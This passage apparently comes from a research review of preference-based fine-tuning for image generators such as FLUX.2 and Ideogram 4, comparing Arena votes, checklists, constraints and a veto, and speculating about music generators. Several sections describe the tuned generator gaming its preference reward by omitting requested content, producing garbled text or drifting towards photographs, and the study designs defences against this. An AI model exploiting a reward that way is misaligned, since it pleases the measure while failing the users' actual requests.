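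Ban and colleagues also ran the same training with PickScore, a public reward model trained on about 500,000 choices. Of the two generators, the one tuned with PickScore had a lower win rate when Gemini judged them (58.1% versus 64.2%) but a higher one when GPT-5.4 did (61.1% versus 56.1%). The two reward models use different networks as well as different votes, so even a consistent result wouldn't have isolated the effect of data size.

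The choice of training prompts affected the results about as much as the last few million votes did. Tuning on 100,000 unfiltered prompts gave results 3.6 points worse than tuning on 10,000 filtered ones.

### What the votes missed

With the preference reward alone, FLUX.2 won 50.7% of comparisons with its original version, so five million votes brought no clear improvement. Ideogram 4 won only 26.6%, even though its run also included a reward for correctly written text. For FLUX.2, dropping the other two rewards lowered the win rate by 13.5 points, nearly four times as much as cutting the votes to 100,000 did.

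When FLUX.2 was trained on preferences alone, its images stayed at least as attractive as the original model's but increasingly left out what the prompt had requested. The more beautiful image may win the vote even if it lacks one of ten requested objects, so the generator can raise its reward by making images more beautiful while omitting some of the requested content.

Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Arena-T2I Hard*, had already compared votes with text adherence. They turned each of 310 complicated prompts from Arena's users into about 30 yes-or-no questions and tested 11 image generators. Recraft V4 ranked 29th on Arena's leaderboard but satisfied 78.7% of the requirements, while HunyuanImage 3.0 ranked 15th and satisfied 60.9%. Across the 11 generators, the two orderings have a rank correlation of about 0.65, so the paper's conclusion that a high rank fails to predict text adherence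 is too strong. The test prompts average 430 words, far more than a typical prompt on the site, so most votes come from easier tests of text adherence.

A reward model can rank finished generators well and still be a poor training target. Arena uses its reward models to estimate the scores of new generators before enough people have voted. In a test on newly released generators, the estimates had a rank correlation above 0.98 with scores from live votes, but nobody had trained those generators to maximise that reward.

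### One prompt through the composed reward

One of Ban and colleagues' evaluation prompts describes a colouring-book page with a symmetrical mandala made of charms from a baby's mobile: moons, tiny skulls, cassettes and keys. Suppose the generator makes two images from it. Image A is a glossy, photographic mandala with no skulls, and image B is a plain line drawing with everything in the prompt. The questions below come from the study, but the two images and their scores are invented.

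1. **Checklist for requested content.** Before training, a language model turned the prompt into 16 yes-or-no questions. A vision model answers them for each image. "Are the skulls tiny?" depends on "Are there skulls in the image?", so an image without skulls automatically fails both. Image A fails three questions about skulls and one about the colouring-book style, for a score of 12 out of 16. Image B scores 16.
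2. **Constraint.** A language model also labelled each prompt as strict, neutral or open to additions. This one is strict, so five more questions check for such things as a plain white background and no unrequested objects. Image A scores 3 out of 5 and image B scores 5. For an open prompt, such as "cat in red moccasins", this reward is switched off.
3. **Separate normalisation.** As in GDPO, training normalises each reward before adding them up, here across the current batch of images. All three get the same weight.
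4. **Veto.** A detector compares image A with the original generator's image for the same prompt. If image A is more photographic, it loses any positive preference score. A negative score would stay as it was.
5. **Averaging.** The developers train one copy of the generator without the veto and another with it, then average the changes to their parameters.

| Normalised score | Image A | Image B |
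|---|---|---|
| Preference | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| Requested content (batch average 75%, standard deviation 12.5 points) | 0 | +2.0 |
| Constraint (batch average 80%, standard deviation 20 points) | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| Total without the veto | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| Total with the veto | −1.0 | +3.5 |

Image A scores higher on preference alone, but image B scores higher under the other two rewards. The veto matters because training compares each image's reward with the average for the 24 images made for the same prompt. If that average is 0, the veto makes the generator move away from image A instead of towards it. Image B gains nothing for avoiding the photographic style, so the generator can't earn extra reward by passing the detector.

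The parts overlap, so equal weights on the three rewards don't give every fault equal weight. The missing skulls lower image A's score on both lists, while the photographic style lowers both scores and triggers the veto.

### What each part contributed

The next table shows win rates against the original FLUX.2. "Arena" and "PickScore" are the reward models that supplied the preference score.

| Training | Gemini judging: Arena | Gemini judging: PickScore | GPT-5.4 judging: Arena | GPT-5.4 judging: PickScore |
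|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 46.1% | 41.7% | 51.7% |
| Checklist only | 36.6% | 36.6% | 36.7% | 36.7% |
| Preference and checklist | 58.9% | 57.7% | 55.7% | 53.7% |
| With the constraint on every prompt | 60.5% | 52.0% | 55.6% | 49.9% |
| With the constraint on strict prompts only | 64.2% | 58.1% | 56.1% | 61.1% |
| With the veto as well | 63.5% | 57.1% | 56.7% | 58.5% |
| Average of the last two | 66.0% | 62.6% | 57.2% | 62.3% |

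**Normalisation.** The study has no run without separate normalisation. *Arena-T2I Hard* compared separate normalisation with simply adding a checklist score and a preference score. Separate normalisation won 51.3% of the time on 1,000 prompts, which is too close to 50% to establish a benefit.

The checklist and the preference reward each did badly alone but much better together. With the checklist alone, the images lost fine detail and sometimes the requested style.

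**Constraint.** The checklist can lead a generator to overstate what the prompt specifies. One prompt called for children's toys to appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. After training on preference and the checklist, the generator also put a solid wooden horse on the table. Applying the constraint to every prompt removed some additions like this, but it also stripped harmless detail from backgrounds. Applying it only to strict prompts raised the win rate, as judged by Gemini, by 3.7 points with Arena's reward model and 6.1 with PickScore.

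The restriction depends on a language model to identify strict prompts. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts as strict or not, and their labels matched the model's 89.5% of the time.

Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures of the generator trained without a veto and found two recurring exploits, garbled text and drift towards photographs. Vetoing these hardly changed the overall win rate, but it changed the reasons for winning. Clean text accounted for 9% of wins, up from 3%, and text adherence for 16%, up from 9%.

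How the researchers used the detectors in the reward mattered more than whether they included them. Adding the detectors' results as another reward gave a win rate of 52.6%, compared with 63.5% for using them as a veto. The win rate was 55.9% when the researchers applied the veto even where the prompt made it irrelevant, such as penalising photographic style when the user wanted a photograph. With PickScore, applying the veto in these irrelevant cases made almost no difference.

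**Averaging.** The copies trained with and without the veto often failed on different prompts. One clearly lost to the original generator on 204 prompts and the other on 234, with only 92 in common. As a control, the researchers averaged two copies saved during a single run. This gave 64.4% with Arena's reward model and 56.1% with PickScore, compared with 66.0% and 62.6% for averaging the two different runs. Only the PickScore difference is larger than the margin of error.

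On Ideogram 4, the developers used only the first three rewards and the reward for written text, because they saw no clear exploits to veto. Adding the checklist raised the win rate from 26.6% to 40.1%, and adding the constraint on strict prompts raised it to 55.3%.

### How far to trust the win rates

The 95% interval for the best FLUX.2 result runs from 63.5% to 68.3%. It reflects random variation in the choice of test prompts, but not in training. Each training run used only one random seed, so repeating the runs with other seeds could change a difference of one or two points.

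The developers also picked the best of five saved copies from each run, using the same 1,000 prompts they used for the published results. If all five were equally good and their errors were independent, the winner would look about 1.5 points better than it was. This exaggeration is too small to explain a win rate of 66%, but it is as large as some of the gaps between methods. Those comparisons are less affected because each method had the same advantage.

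Ban and colleagues repeated the test on 791 prompts from another benchmark, which they had not used to choose the copies, and the averaged model won 60.1% of comparisons. They attribute the smaller gain to simpler prompts, though some of the drop may be because they chose the copies using the earlier benchmark. Adding the constraint only on strict prompts raised the result only from 55.6%, with preference and the checklist alone, to 56.3%. Applying it to every prompt lowered the result to 49.9%. The evidence for limiting the constraint to strict prompts is therefore stronger than the evidence for using it at all.

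The judges are another source of uncertainty. Gemini models wrote the checklists, labelled the strict prompts and filtered the training prompts, so a Gemini judge may apply the same interpretation of what a prompt requires. GPT-5.4 had no such role, and it gave the averaged model 57.2%, compared with 66.0% from the Gemini judge.

### Live votes

Visitors to Arena then compared the tuned models with other generators without knowing which was which. The last column shows each Elo gain as an expected win rate against the original model.

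| Model | Arena score | Gain | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2, original | 1132.8 ± 14 | – | – |
| FLUX.2, tuned without the veto | 1190.3 | 57.5 | 58% |
| FLUX.2, average of two runs | 1202.1 ± 13 | 69 | 60% |
| Ideogram 4, original | 1204 ± 4 | – | – |
| Ideogram 4, tuned without the veto | 1223.5 ± 13 | 19.5 | 53% |

If the errors in the two FLUX.2 scores are independent, the 69-point gain has a margin of about 19 points, which puts the expected win rate between 57% and 62%. The starting score may also have been low, since Arena (2026) gave FLUX.2 a score of 1150 ± 5 on the public leaderboard of June 5. Measured from that score, the gain is 52 points, or a 57% win rate. But Ban and colleagues' own run of the original model is the fairer baseline because they kept the settings the same.

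This is still a substantial improvement for an already strong model. For comparison, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reports a gain of 79 points between two releases of the company's image generator.

The live result is stronger evidence than either language model's judgement, but it doesn't show what the five million votes contributed. Measuring that would require live votes on a version of FLUX.2 tuned with PickScore, or with a reward model trained on fewer votes. The votes used to train the reward model and the prompts used in tuning also came from Arena, so the live votes measure how well the tuned generators please Arena's users, who may differ from other people in taste and in what they ask for.

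### What should carry over to music

If music followed the same curve, more votes would help most where data are scarcest. The open collections behind TuneJury and CMI-RM hold fewer than 20,000 human-labelled pairs each. MusicRL's private collection of 300,000 choices is already at a size where the image results rose slowly. But Arena's votes compare more than 100 generators, while each MusicRL pair came from a single generator. A larger collection of near-identical pairs might add less than a smaller, more varied one.

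MusicRL, trained on users' choices alone, won 74% of comparisons with MusicLM, whereas FLUX.2 gained almost nothing from votes. The starting models may explain the difference, as with the two sizes of Janus-Pro, since MusicLM was an early generator and FLUX.2 already made good pictures. Today's song generators are more like FLUX.2, so votes alone will probably improve them less than they improved MusicLM. This is a guess, because the two results were judged differently, the music by people and the images by language models.

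Checking text adherence is easier for images than for music. *Arena-T2I Hard* had a person answer 1,810 checklist questions about 100 generated images, and the vision model used in its training gave the same answer 91.9% of the time. Some musical requests are also easy to check, because software can transcribe lyrics, estimate tempo and measure length. A request for a saxophone solo after the second chorus is harder, because the model has to find the chorus and pick out one instrument in a mix. The best automatic adherence score in Ma and colleagues' test matched people's choices between music clips only 70.4% of the time. Comparing two clips is a different task from answering one question, but the result suggests that a model would make more errors on a musical checklist.

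Those errors could also have larger effects. If the model fails to detect the saxophone, every question about the saxophone scores "no". The image prompts used for training typically produced 17 questions each, while "soulful jazz for a dinner party" might produce three or four, so one wrong answer would change the score much more. The constraint also has little effect on loose requests like that one, though it would suit "instrumental only" or "no drums".

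Musicality has no obvious checklist, and the closest evidence on whether one could work comes from visual beauty. In one experiment, *Arena-T2I Hard* replaced PickScore with a list of questions about how attractive each image was. The resulting generator won 48.3% of comparisons with the one trained on PickScore and the ordinary checklist. That difference is small enough to be chance, so questions about beauty may work nearly as well as votes, but training with them took about ten times as much computation.

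*Explicit reward criteria for visual generation* is more optimistic about written criteria, arguing that models that process images have already learned what people prefer, and that the usual single scores and pairwise choices make poor use of this knowledge. That is less plausible for music, at least with the audio model that Ma and colleagues tested, which matched people's musicality choices only 60.4% of the time. Written criteria can't make up for a model that misses what listeners hear. For now, judgements of musicality probably have to come from people's votes, so a music generator would still need safeguards against exploiting the preference reward.

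A veto could provide some of that protection without a definition of musicality. A detector could check an instrumental clip for the false vocals that appeared in training with TuneJury, or compare a tuned model's ambient track with the original model's to see whether it had drifted towards pop. A clip that failed either check would lose its positive preference score. The system would have to skip the corresponding check when a prompt asked for vocals or pop.
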